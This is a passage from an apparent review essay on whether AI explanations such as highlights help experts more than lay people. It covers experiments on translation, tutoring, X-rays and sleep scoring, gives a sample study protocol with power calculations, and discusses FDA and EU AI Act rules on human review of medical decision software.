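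In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first without help and then with one of four aids. Program-generated highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve their decisions.

The most useful aid was a table of questions about the advice, with one set of answers from the English original and another from a machine translation of the Spanish version back into English. Someone who can't read Spanish can see that two English answers disagree, even without being able to judge a highlighted Spanish phrase. Both the missing step and the effort of checking would predict this result. Written explanations by a language model also improved decisions, but people with highlights or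 written explanations changed more right answers to wrong ones than people who could compare English texts.

The two experiments are not a fair test of whether expertise changes the effect of highlights, because the professionals were editing translations while the lay participants were deciding whether to share them, the languages differed, and only six translators saw each kind of highlight. The lay participants could also use the highlights without understanding them, since the colours marked errors as minor, major or critical. If the colours did not help, the program may have been poor at judging which errors were dangerous.

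Evidence from clinical notes is weaker still. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tested a system that flags facts missing from medical summaries. The share of omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the flags, but the study counted a flagged omission as found even if the clinician did nothing about it.

### Tutors and lay people with the same highlights

The fairest comparison is in *AI Knows Best?*, where Chen, Li and colleagues gave 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific the same task and the same AI. After a short lesson on effective praise, both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student well, for example by crediting the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". The AI was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words it classified as good praise.

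This table shows how accuracy changed when participants saw an explanation as well as the AI's answer. The figures follow from the published averages.

| Explanation | Group | Change, AI-right (points) | Change, AI-wrong (points) | Change over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Tutors | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Highlights | Lay people | +3.4 | −3.7 | +2.0 |
| Written reasoning | Tutors | +5.1 | −9.0 | +2.3 |
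| Written reasoning | Lay people | +1.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |

Highlights hardly affected the tutors but made lay people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Lay people gained more than the tutors overall because the AI was usually right. The expert–lay interaction for highlights was therefore about −2 points over all cases but +4 points when the AI was wrong. The lay people resembled the lay reader in the worked example, who finds nearly every highlight convincing.

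These differences are small, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether highlights affected the two groups differently. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. Tutors were also not clearly experts at this task. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they were right 70% of the time and lay people 71%.

The highlights also raised the average time per answer, from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds among tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds among lay people, so they did not make checking faster. If Fok and Weld are right, it is no surprise that neither group became much more accurate.

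### An answer already in mind

Fok and Weld describe findings in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view became anchored to the AI's answer. This fits the skin researchers' idea that clinicians check an AI against a diagnosis they already have.

But answering first did not protect the lay people in the experiments on skin conditions and news. Already having an answer may help only people who know enough to defend it. If so, this account adds little to the explanation based on the missing step.

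Lay people can also test an explanation when they have something to test it against, as some participants in *Show me the evidence* did with the excerpts from the AI's sources. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants said they used the excerpts in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's verdict in 41.1%.

Trained people don't always resist a wrong explanation either. When the tutors saw written reasoning, they became 9 points less accurate on cases the AI got wrong, a larger drop than among lay people. They did not have to commit to an answer first, so this result doesn't rule out the idea that already having an answer helps people resist. An experiment would support that idea more strongly if experts who normally resist an AI's mistakes stopped doing so when they saw its explanation before the case.

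### Too much for novices, nothing new for experts

Education researchers use the term "expertise reversal effect" for their finding that teaching methods that help beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as students learn more. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment on coordinate geometry. Students who knew little did better on a later test if they had studied worked examples than if they had practised solving problems. Students who knew more did about equally well with either method, so the benefit disappeared with expertise but did not reverse.

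*Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that experts have already organised their knowledge in a way that lets them process information efficiently. Detailed guidance makes them attend to things they already know. Novices lack this organised knowledge, so guidance can save them effort, but a badly designed explanation can use up attention they need for the task.

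Researchers can use this account to explain almost any result from a study of AI explanations. They can say that novices who gain needed the guidance, that novices who don't gain were overloaded by it, and that experts who gain nothing already knew it. Researchers can test the account only if they say in advance what will be new to each group and how much each can take in.

*Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) tested novices and experts as they inserted needles into a model of a prostate while a headset displayed visual cues. A cue that showed the needle's path made novices more accurate but had no comparable benefit for experts, as the expertise reversal effect predicts. Another cue, called the window, made novices about 28% slower when shown by itself, while experts with the window were about 12% faster and pulled the needle back about half as often. Overload could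 explain the novices' result, but the experts' gain shows that a cue that burdens beginners can still help people who know the task well.

The general explanations seem to have been redundant for the moderators, who already knew the policy they repeated. Four fifths of the moderators said they looked at these explanations only when in doubt, and another 12% ignored them. The explanations did not slow the moderators down on average, so redundant material may do little harm if people can skip it.

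The translators in Sarti and colleagues' study complained more. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction" because they often marked text that was not wrong. Two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them on medical abstracts, and some took twice as long. The same proportion worked faster with them on social media posts. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results on the planted errors suggest they were mistaken, so an expert's feeling that an explanation is redundant is not good evidence that it is redundant.

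Evidence that explanations overload lay people is mixed. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that lay people's opinions of six kinds of written explanation varied with the mental effort involved and the decision being explained, but the study collected ratings and did not measure accuracy. The Quizbowl novices did worse than expected when they saw guesses and evidence together. In the tutoring experiment, however, lay people were most accurate when they saw both highlights and written reasoning (76.8%), and they took no longer than with highlights alone. Quizbowl players had to read under time pressure while new words kept appearing, which may make extra material hard to use.

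### When less specialised readers gain most

Arrows on X-rays seemed to help emergency and internal medicine physicians slightly more than radiologists. This may be because the arrows were more often redundant for radiologists, who needed less help finding the abnormality, while the other physicians could interpret it once they saw it. Highlights may therefore help most when readers can interpret a finding but might overlook it. To test this, researchers would need to show specialists, other professionals and lay people the same highlights on the same cases.

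Less accurate people can gain more simply because they have more mistakes to correct. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. They work with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise rely on themselves:

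accuracy with the AI = 0.1 + 0.9 × accuracy alone

Avery rises from 80% to 82% and Blake from 50% to 55%. Blake gains more, although both are equally good at checking the AI. A larger gain among less specialised people is therefore compatible with Fok and Weld's theory.

Neither the X-ray nor the tutoring experiment found that people who could not judge a highlight used it to catch more of the AI's mistakes. That result would have been much harder to explain. In the X-ray experiment, the arrows always accompanied correct advice, and in the tutoring experiment, lay people gained by agreeing with an AI that was usually right.

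## How to design a study that can show an expert–lay difference

Most of the experiments described so far could not have shown that an explanation helps experts more than lay people, even if it does. They gave the two groups different tasks or recruited too few experts, and hardly any tested whether the explanation's effect differed between the groups. Researchers can avoid these problems when they design a study, before collecting any data. Two experiments show how much design choices can change a conclusion.

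### Two conclusions that depended on the design

Buçinca and colleagues tested ingredient lists and similar plates as explanations in two tasks, using the same 24 photographs of meals. In one task, 183 crowdworkers saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's answers and explanations to help.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
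|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI that showed similar plates more | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy on the AI's mistakes, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the AI's mistakes, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

A researcher using only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Asking only about preferences in the judgement task would have led them to choose the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

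They attribute the contrast to the prediction task forcing people to pay attention to the explanations. Asking people to talk through their decisions may have a similar effect. When 11 people, mostly graduate students, judged the food while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people did in the prediction task. The group was small and unusual, but the result is a reason not to ask participants for their reasoning while they decide.

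In their fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues revised the earlier experiment in which explanations had seemed to help the same analysts. They restored the real share of fraud, measured lost revenue, and let analysts pass doubtful transactions to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Under their formula for lost revenue, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the merchant $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud, while blocking a legitimate one costs $80.

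Accuracy was a poor guide to lost revenue. Seeing the model's risk score raised analysts' accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but the share of revenue lost hardly changed, from 9.5% to 8.9%. With the score, analysts blocked fewer honest customers but didn't catch more fraud. Approving every transaction would have given about 85% accuracy, higher than the analysts achieved in any condition.

Explanations did not measurably improve even accuracy, which ranged from 80.9% to 83.2% with the three real explanation methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which change removed the earlier benefit. Their experiment is also weak evidence that explanations have no effect on lost revenue, since 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds. But a merchant who relied on the earlier experiment would have bought a tool that slowed its analysts for no measurable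 gain.

### The claim and the task

A testable claim specifies the users, the decision, the explanation and the alternative. For example, a study could test the claim that highlighting a sentence in a medicine leaflet improves pharmacists' decisions more than lay people's, compared with showing the AI's answer alone. "Highlights help experts" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the decision or the alternative.

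Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that researchers should start from what users need the explanation for. An engineer looking for faults in a model may want every detail, while someone deciding whether to take its advice may mainly need to know when it is likely to be wrong. Liao and colleagues point out that asking people to predict the model's answer does not measure whether they can tell when that answer is likely to be wrong.

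Experts and lay people need the same cases and the same way of answering. Lay people must be able to attempt the task without help, which rules out Quizbowl, but expertise must also affect how well people do it, or there will be no interaction between expertise and explanations.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) deliberately removed the effect of prior knowledge by having participants judge explanations of an AI's bird identifications without seeing the species names. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they had to pick the right answer from four, each with an explanation, they were correct only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This design is useful for testing what an explanation conveys by itself. An expert–lay study should keep the names, because its purpose is to measure what an ornithologist can add to the explanation.

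### Measuring expertise

A job title is only a rough sign of expertise, and people's ratings of their own skill can be worse, as the journalists and crowdworkers showed. A short test of subject knowledge is better, but it should not reuse the cases that measure the explanation's effect. If researchers classify people as experts because they did well on those cases without AI, some of those people will just have been lucky. Their scores will tend to fall on the next set of cases, and researchers may wrongly attribute the drop to the explanation.

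If the claim is about pharmacists, the main comparison should be between pharmacists and other people, even if the study also tests domain knowledge. The test can show whether the groups differ in that knowledge and whether, within each group, people who know more gain more from the explanations. Knowledge of machine learning needs a separate question.

Pharmacists differ from lay users in age, income and interest in the task as well as in knowledge, so a study of existing professionals can show which group benefits more from explanations, but not that knowledge is the reason.

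### What to compare

Participants should work under at least three conditions: without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with its answer and an explanation. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) used all three for news stories. Many studies omit the answer-only condition, as the lung cancer experiment did. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe another experiment that omitted it, in which Lundberg and colleagues found that five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's prediction and explanation than with neither.

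A useful control is a random highlight that marks as much text as the real one, but in an arbitrary place. If people do as well with random highlights as with real ones, they aren't benefiting from what the real highlights mark. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested random features and plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts felt less confident with both and rated the information as worse, so ratings alone would have made the real explanations look valuable, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

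Random highlights can also help explain an expert–lay difference. If experts gain more because they understand why the highlighted words matter, replacing real highlights with random ones should hurt them more than it hurts lay people. A misleading highlight, which marks a passage that seems to support the wrong answer, is a harsher test. Researchers can use it in cases the AI gets right to see whether people abandon a correct answer when the evidence shown for it looks bad.

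Cases where the AI is wrong need particular care because most studies have so few of them. A participant with an even chance of being right on each of two such cases will score 0%, 50% or 100%, and luck alone gives these scores a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 35 percentage points. With 12 cases, it is 14 points.

Adding more AI-right and AI-wrong cases, while keeping the AI-wrong ones a minority, is safer than making the AI wrong half of the time, because participants may learn to ignore an AI that is wrong that often. Researchers can report the effects on AI-right and AI-wrong cases separately, and then weight them by how often the real AI is right. The timing of mistakes also matters, because an early one can reduce trust for the rest of the session. Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's mistakes at the same six positions for everyone but varied which meals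 appeared there.

### Eight sleep scorers and four recordings

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on eight professional sleep scorers doing their real job. All had at least four years of experience. They looked for arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. An AI suggested where arousals began, either with no further information or with its confidence and the signals that had influenced it. Scorers either had this help from the start or used it to check marks they had already made alone.

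The study measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a scorer misses arousals or marks false ones. Whether the AI helped depended on the answer key. The scorers' F1 rose from 0.42 alone to 0.56 with the AI when the key was the clinic's own marks, but it was 0.57 both with and without the AI when the key was a consensus of the clinic's marks and the scorers' unaided marks. The AI had learned from marks made at that clinic, so it may just have moved the scorers towards the clinic's style. Agreement between scorers was barely above chance, so neither key is clearly right. A study of explanations should get its answer key from people who did not train the AI and are not taking part.

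Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to check their work. However, each condition used a recording from a different patient, and all eight scorers worked on the same recording within a condition. To adjust for differences between recordings, the researchers divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording.

| How scorers used the AI | AI alone (F1) | Scorers with AI (F1) | Ratio |
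|---|---|---|---|
| To check, suggestions only | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| To check, with explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The ratio rises when the scorers do better or when the AI does worse. For checking, the ratio of 0.90 is 30% higher than 0.69, but the scorers' F1 was only about 13% higher, and the rest of the increase comes from the AI's weaker performance on that recording. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with explanations than without. The data are therefore only weak evidence that explanations made the scorers more accurate.

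Rotating the four recordings through the four conditions would have solved this problem without extra resources, because each recording would then have appeared both with and without explanations. Adding more scorers would not have solved it.

Ratings were again more favourable than performance. Scorers rated the AI's usefulness 9.0 out of 10 with explanations and 7.4 without. One scorer praised the AI for marking 95% of arousals correctly and accepted nearly all of its suggestions, but had the lowest F1 against the consensus. Explanations roughly doubled the median time, from 38 to 66 minutes when scorers used the AI for checking and from 18 to 36 minutes when they used it from the start, although the researchers had asked them to engage with the explanations.

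### Allowing for both people and cases

Even when every case appears in every condition, a study with few cases can mislead. A highlight may suit two of eight news stories unusually well, and adding a thousand readers won't show whether it would work on other stories. Suppose the expert–lay interaction varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 15 points. With eight stories, the average interaction has a margin of error of about 10 points, however many people take part. Using 48 stories reduces the margin to about 4 points.

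The analysis should therefore treat both the people and the cases as samples. A mixed-effects logistic regression does this by predicting each answer separately:

log-odds of a right answer = group + condition + (group × condition) + participant + case

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The participant and case terms account for some people being better than others and some cases being harder. The model should also let the explanation's effect vary between participants and between cases, or the results will look more certain than they are. The term in brackets is the expert–lay interaction.

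### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Experts who score 95% without an explanation can gain at most 5 points from one. This ceiling effect can make an explanation look useless for experts, just as the floor effect in the skin experiment could have hidden harm to the physicians' performance. Either effect can create an apparent interaction between expertise and explanation or hide a real one.

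The choice of scale can reverse which group appears to benefit more. Suppose a highlight raises experts' accuracy from 90% to 96% and lay people's from 60% to 75%. Lay people gain more in percentage points (15 against 6), but a regression on log-odds would show a larger effect for experts, because their odds of being right rise by a factor of 2.7 (from 9 to 24) while lay people's odds double (from 1.5 to 3).

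For most practical claims, percentage points are the better scale because they correspond to the number of decisions that change. Researchers can fit the regression and convert its predictions into percentages, but they should choose the scale before they see the data.

Researchers can use a pilot study to avoid cases that are too easy or too hard for either group. If both groups are right on roughly 60% to 80% of cases without AI, each group's accuracy has room to rise or fall. Researchers should check the cases the AI gets wrong separately, since these are often harder for people too.

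### How many people

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 10-point gain in one group. Participants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real (80% power), using the usual two-sided 5% test. The number needed in each condition is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 35

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An interaction combines four averages instead of two, and each adds its own noise, so the 2 becomes a 4:

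*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 71

The study therefore needs 71 people in each of four cells (experts and lay people, with and without the explanation), or 284 in total, compared with about 70 to detect the effect in one group. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take four times the 284.

The experiment by Schmitt and colleagues on news stories had 8 journalists and 134 crowdworkers without explanations, and 9 journalists and 140 crowdworkers with highlights. With the same standard deviation, the smallest interaction it could reliably detect is:

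2.8 × 0.15 × √(1/8 + 1/9 + 1/134 + 1/140) ≈ 0.21

The four cells contained 291 people, slightly more than the 284 needed to detect a 10-point interaction with groups of equal size. But there were so few journalists that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 21 points or larger, and the journalists had far less room than that to improve. Even an unlimited number of crowdworkers would have lowered the 21 points only to 20. With 140 crowdworkers per cell, the study would have needed about 48 journalists per cell to detect a 10-point interaction.

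The standard deviation of 0.15 depends on how many cases each participant judges. If someone has a 75% chance of being right on each case, luck alone gives their score on eight cases a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 24 cases, this falls to 0.09, so longer sessions can partly make up for a shortage of experts.

A study needs even fewer participants if each person works both with and without the explanation, because differences in skill largely cancel out. If scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 35 experts and 35 lay people instead of 142 of each. However, each person has to judge twice as many cases, and what they learn in one condition may affect how they behave in the next, so the order of the conditions should vary between participants.

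### "Significant in one group only"

A significant effect in only one group does not show that an explanation helps that group more, but many papers draw this conclusion after testing each group separately. Suppose highlights raise accuracy by exactly 6 points among both crowdworkers and journalists, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The p-value would be about 0.001 with 140 crowdworkers per condition and about 0.4 with nine journalists per condition. The paper would report that highlights help lay people but not experts, although the effects are identical.

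Researchers who want to claim a difference between groups have to test that difference and report its margin of error. With 71 people in each of four cells, the margin is about 7 points either way, so an estimate near zero would make a 10-point interaction unlikely. If the margin were 15 points, a 10-point interaction would still be plausible.

Researchers should also preregister the study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. A study with several explanations, outcomes and types of case allows dozens of comparisons, and 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. The plan should name one interaction as the main test and specify the outcome, scale, number of participants and exclusion rules. Researchers can still explore everything else, as long as they label it as exploration.

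### Recruitment, pay and chatbots

Experts are hard to recruit. Kraft and colleagues paid each scorer €300 for about five and a half hours, but many they approached refused, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would be giving away their expertise. Those who agreed may have been friendlier to AI than those who refused. Researchers should record how many people refuse and why. They can also recruit through several employers or a professional association so that participants don't all come from one workplace.

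Experts and lay users need similar reasons to be careful. A fair arrangement is to pay each group its usual hourly rate plus the same bonus for each right answer. Pay should also be the same across conditions. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2 for the seven-minute prediction task and $5 for the ten-minute judgement task, so people in the second had more reason to try.

Attention checks remove people who aren't reading, but they can make the expert and lay groups less comparable. Schmitt and colleagues excluded 167 of 600 participants who failed screening questions. If such checks remove a quarter of the lay people and hardly any experts, the remaining lay people will be more careful than the public. Researchers should apply the same checks to both groups, preferably before assigning anyone to a condition, and report how many people fail in each group. Buçinca and colleagues asked "What color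 is the sky?", but this question can't screen out chatbots because they can answer it as easily as people can.

Chatbots are a serious problem for this kind of study because lay participants who consult one are no longer working as lay people, and they may use AI in the condition meant to exclude it. Suppose an explanation adds 10 points in both groups, but a fifth of the lay people get all their answers from a chatbot. The average effect among lay people would shrink to 8 points, and the explanation would falsely appear to help experts by 2 points more.

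Estimates of how often survey participants use chatbots to answer vary widely. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey by Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero in which nearly a third of Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from another company. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. The two estimates measure different things, since someone may use a chatbot occasionally without using it in a given survey. Both concern surveys with written answers, so they are weak evidence about tasks in which people only click on a choice.

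*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to look for AI-assisted cheating among 928 Prolific participants in 2025. A study of highlights could include one typed question to collect such records, placed at the end so that it doesn't affect how people make decisions. Asking people not to use chatbots is sensible but can have side effects. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), workers who received this request wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

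None of these measures catches someone who reads a chatbot's answer on their phone and then clicks it. Kraft and colleagues watched every session through screen sharing, which would catch a chatbot on the same screen but takes a lot of staff time. Watching a random subset of each group would at least show whether unsupervised participants do suspiciously well without AI.

### A sample protocol

This protocol tests whether highlighted evidence in medicine leaflets helps pharmacists more than lay people. In one case, a person already takes naproxen, and the highlighted warning in an ibuprofen leaflet is against taking ibuprofen with "other NSAIDs", a family of painkillers. Lay people can read the warning but may not know, as a pharmacist would, that naproxen is an NSAID.

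| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Highlighting the sentence behind an AI's answer improves pharmacists' accuracy more than lay people's |
| Participants | 80 practising pharmacists and 80 adults without health training |
| Task | Read a one-page leaflet and a short description of a person, then decide whether that person should ask a doctor before taking the medicine |
| Answer key | Three other pharmacists, who do not see the AI's answers; researchers drop cases on which they disagree |
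| Cases | 48, with the AI right on 32 and wrong on 16 |
| Conditions | No AI; answer alone; answer with the real highlight; answer with a random highlight |
| Cases per person | 12 in each condition, including 4 that the AI gets wrong |
| Order | Conditions in random order; each case appears equally often in every condition |
| Test of expertise | 12 short questions about medicines, after the main task |
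| Main outcome | Accuracy over all cases, in percentage points |
| Main test | Gain from the real highlight over the answer alone, pharmacists minus lay people |
| Other planned tests | The same difference on AI-wrong cases; real against random highlights; time per case |
| Pay | Each group's usual hourly rate, plus the same bonus per right answer |
| Exclusions | People who fail either of two reading checks before the first case, or who admit to using a chatbot (with no loss of pay) |

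The AI first picks one sentence from the leaflet and then answers from that sentence alone, as in the system by Eisenstein and colleagues. The researchers select mistakes the AI actually made from a larger set of cases. A random highlight marks a sentence of similar length that the three pharmacists consider irrelevant. Participants can read the whole leaflet in every condition. The researchers tell them that a different AI supplies the answers in each block, so that a bad experience with random highlights is less likely to affect the next block.

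The expertise test comes last because a question about NSAIDs at the start could give lay people the missing fact. A pilot with about 15 people from each group checks that both groups get 60% to 80% of cases right without AI. After the study, participants see the correct answers because some will have read bad advice about medicines they take.

With 80 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an expert–lay interaction of about 10 points. This assumes that people are right on about 70% of cases, so random variation gives each 12-case score a standard deviation of about 13 points. It also assumes that the highlight's effect varies by 8 points between people and the interaction by 10 points between cases. If only the cases where the AI is wrong are counted, the interaction would have to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection, so the study could reliably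 detect only a large difference in overreliance.

The plan also specifies how to interpret the result. If the whole margin of error lies above zero, the study supports the claim. If the margin includes zero and stays within 10 points of zero in both directions, any difference is probably too small to justify separate designs for the two groups. If it includes zero but extends more than 10 points in either direction, the question remains open.

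Finding 80 pharmacists may be the hardest part. With only 40 pharmacists and 80 lay people, the smallest interaction the study could reliably detect would rise to about 12 points. Recruiting 200 lay people instead of 80 would lower it to about 11.

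## Using explainable models where no expert checks the output

US law treats health professionals and patients differently when software recommends a diagnosis or treatment. If a professional can review the reasons for the recommendation, the software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Software that advises patients counts as a device even if it explains its recommendations well. The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can see the reasons will rely on their own judgment, which the experiments only partly support.

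### The US exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the current text of the law, published on the US government's govinfo website, exempt software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and make its recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend that professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

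The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law.

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show what patient information it had and what was missing. For example, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient meets their criteria. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify if it does not show what information it used and which variables mattered most, even if its developers trained it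 on 100,000 cases.

Software for urgent decisions does not qualify either, because FDA thinks professionals would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations and would rely on it too much. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, objects that FDA supports its concern about overreliance with a single paper from 2004. The 2021 X-ray experiment provides newer evidence, because radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, but it did not test urgent decisions.

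In 2022, according to Cooley, software had to offer more than one recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But a professional needs to check, among other things, whether the software has missed another appropriate option.

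The exemption does not cover software that analyses images, such as the skin classifiers described earlier. The FDA classes software as a device if it highlights abnormalities in an image or decides whether a skin lesion is malignant, even when a professional uses it. An ordinary phone photo counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers is always a device under the guidance. FDA doesn't always review it before people use it, because the agency chooses not to enforce some requirements where it considers the risk low. MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data on real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Other products may fall outside FDA review.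 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA.

### Does a licence show that someone can check?

The FDA's definition of a health professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including dentists, pharmacists and physical therapists. The experiments suggest that this definition is too broad to identify people who can check a particular recommendation. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists were much better than other physicians at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but the law treats both groups alike.

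Direct evidence that professionals catch a model's mistakes better than lay people is weaker. Journalists moved less towards the AI's wrong ratings than crowdworkers did, but there were only two wrong ratings. Tutors who saw written reasoning lost more accuracy than lay people when the AI was wrong. Lay people can also check some outputs well, as the English speakers did when they judged a Spanish translation by comparing two sets of English answers.

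These results support a rule based on whether the intended users can check the recommendation with the material and time they have. The requirement that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation partly does this. A licence is still a sensible minimum, because a regulator can verify it much more easily than each user's skill. Doctors can also examine the patient, order another test and ask a colleague, and they may lose their licence if they are careless. A patient reading an explanation at home has few of these ways to check it.

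The larger weakness is that FDA doesn't ask for evidence that professionals who review a model's recommendations reject the wrong ones, though it notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing. A developer could follow the guidance by describing the model clearly, even if most professionals would miss its mistakes.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in avoiding blame, but they have a point, because the maker can measure how often the model fails, while a clinician sees one recommendation at a time.

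### The EU's competent overseers

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, whereas in the US, letting a professional review the reasons can take software out of device regulation. Under Article 14, makers must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

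The experiments suggest that competence is a better criterion than a licence, although the Act sets no test for competence. The Act also leaves a gap for home use, because Article 26 applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that uses a high-risk skin classifier must therefore find a competent overseer, but nobody has that duty when someone uses a similar app at home. The maker must still design the app for oversight.

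These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### Catching an error and contesting a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on an AI system listed as high-risk, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right would cover a refused loan but not the result of a skin app used at home, because no organisation makes a decision there. Article 86 is in a different chapter from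 the postponed duties, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

A lay person can use an explanation to contest a decision even if they could not use one to check a diagnosis. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that the applicant missed payments on a car. She may know nothing about credit models, but she can contest the decision because she knows that she has never owned a car.

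| | Catching an error | Contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|
| When the explanation arrives | Before anyone acts on the output | After the decision |
| Who uses it | The person deciding | The person affected |
| What that person needs | Enough knowledge to tell right outputs from wrong ones | A fact or rule to dispute, and someone with the power to change the decision |
| How to measure success | Wrong outputs rejected and right ones kept | Wrong decisions corrected |

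Faithfulness matters more for contesting a decision than for catching errors. An unfaithful explanation can sometimes help people catch errors, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation, but it gives an applicant the wrong thing to dispute. If the explanation cites the applicant's car but the model refused her because of her postcode, she can correct the record about the car and still be refused.

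A right to contest decisions can't replace checking them, because people rarely contest mistakes in their favour. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 50 applicants and wrongly approves another 50. If half of the first group appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the bank corrects only 20 of its 100 mistakes. In medicine, the most dangerous mistake may look like good news. If an app calls a melanoma harmless, the user has no reason to complain until much later.

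### Asking users to decide first

One way to protect lay users is to ask for their judgment before showing the AI's. In the skin experiment, this made almost no difference to final accuracy, although it probably made lay people somewhat less deferential. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, summarise three earlier experiments with more favourable results. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved people's performance with an AI. Fogliato and colleagues found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs that made people think harder, including deciding first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

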